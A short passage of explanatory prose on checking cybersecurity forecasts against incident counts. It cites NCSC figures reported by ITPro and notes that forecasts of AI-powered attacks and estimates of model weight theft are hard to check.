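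Estimates for common attacks can be checked against counts. The NCSC handled 337 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Its analysts can therefore check each year's expectations against the next year's total. The same report called repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure "likely" within two years, a word too vague to compare with next year's forecast. There is no count of model weight thefts, so an estimate, like a specification, could be years out of date without anybody noticing.
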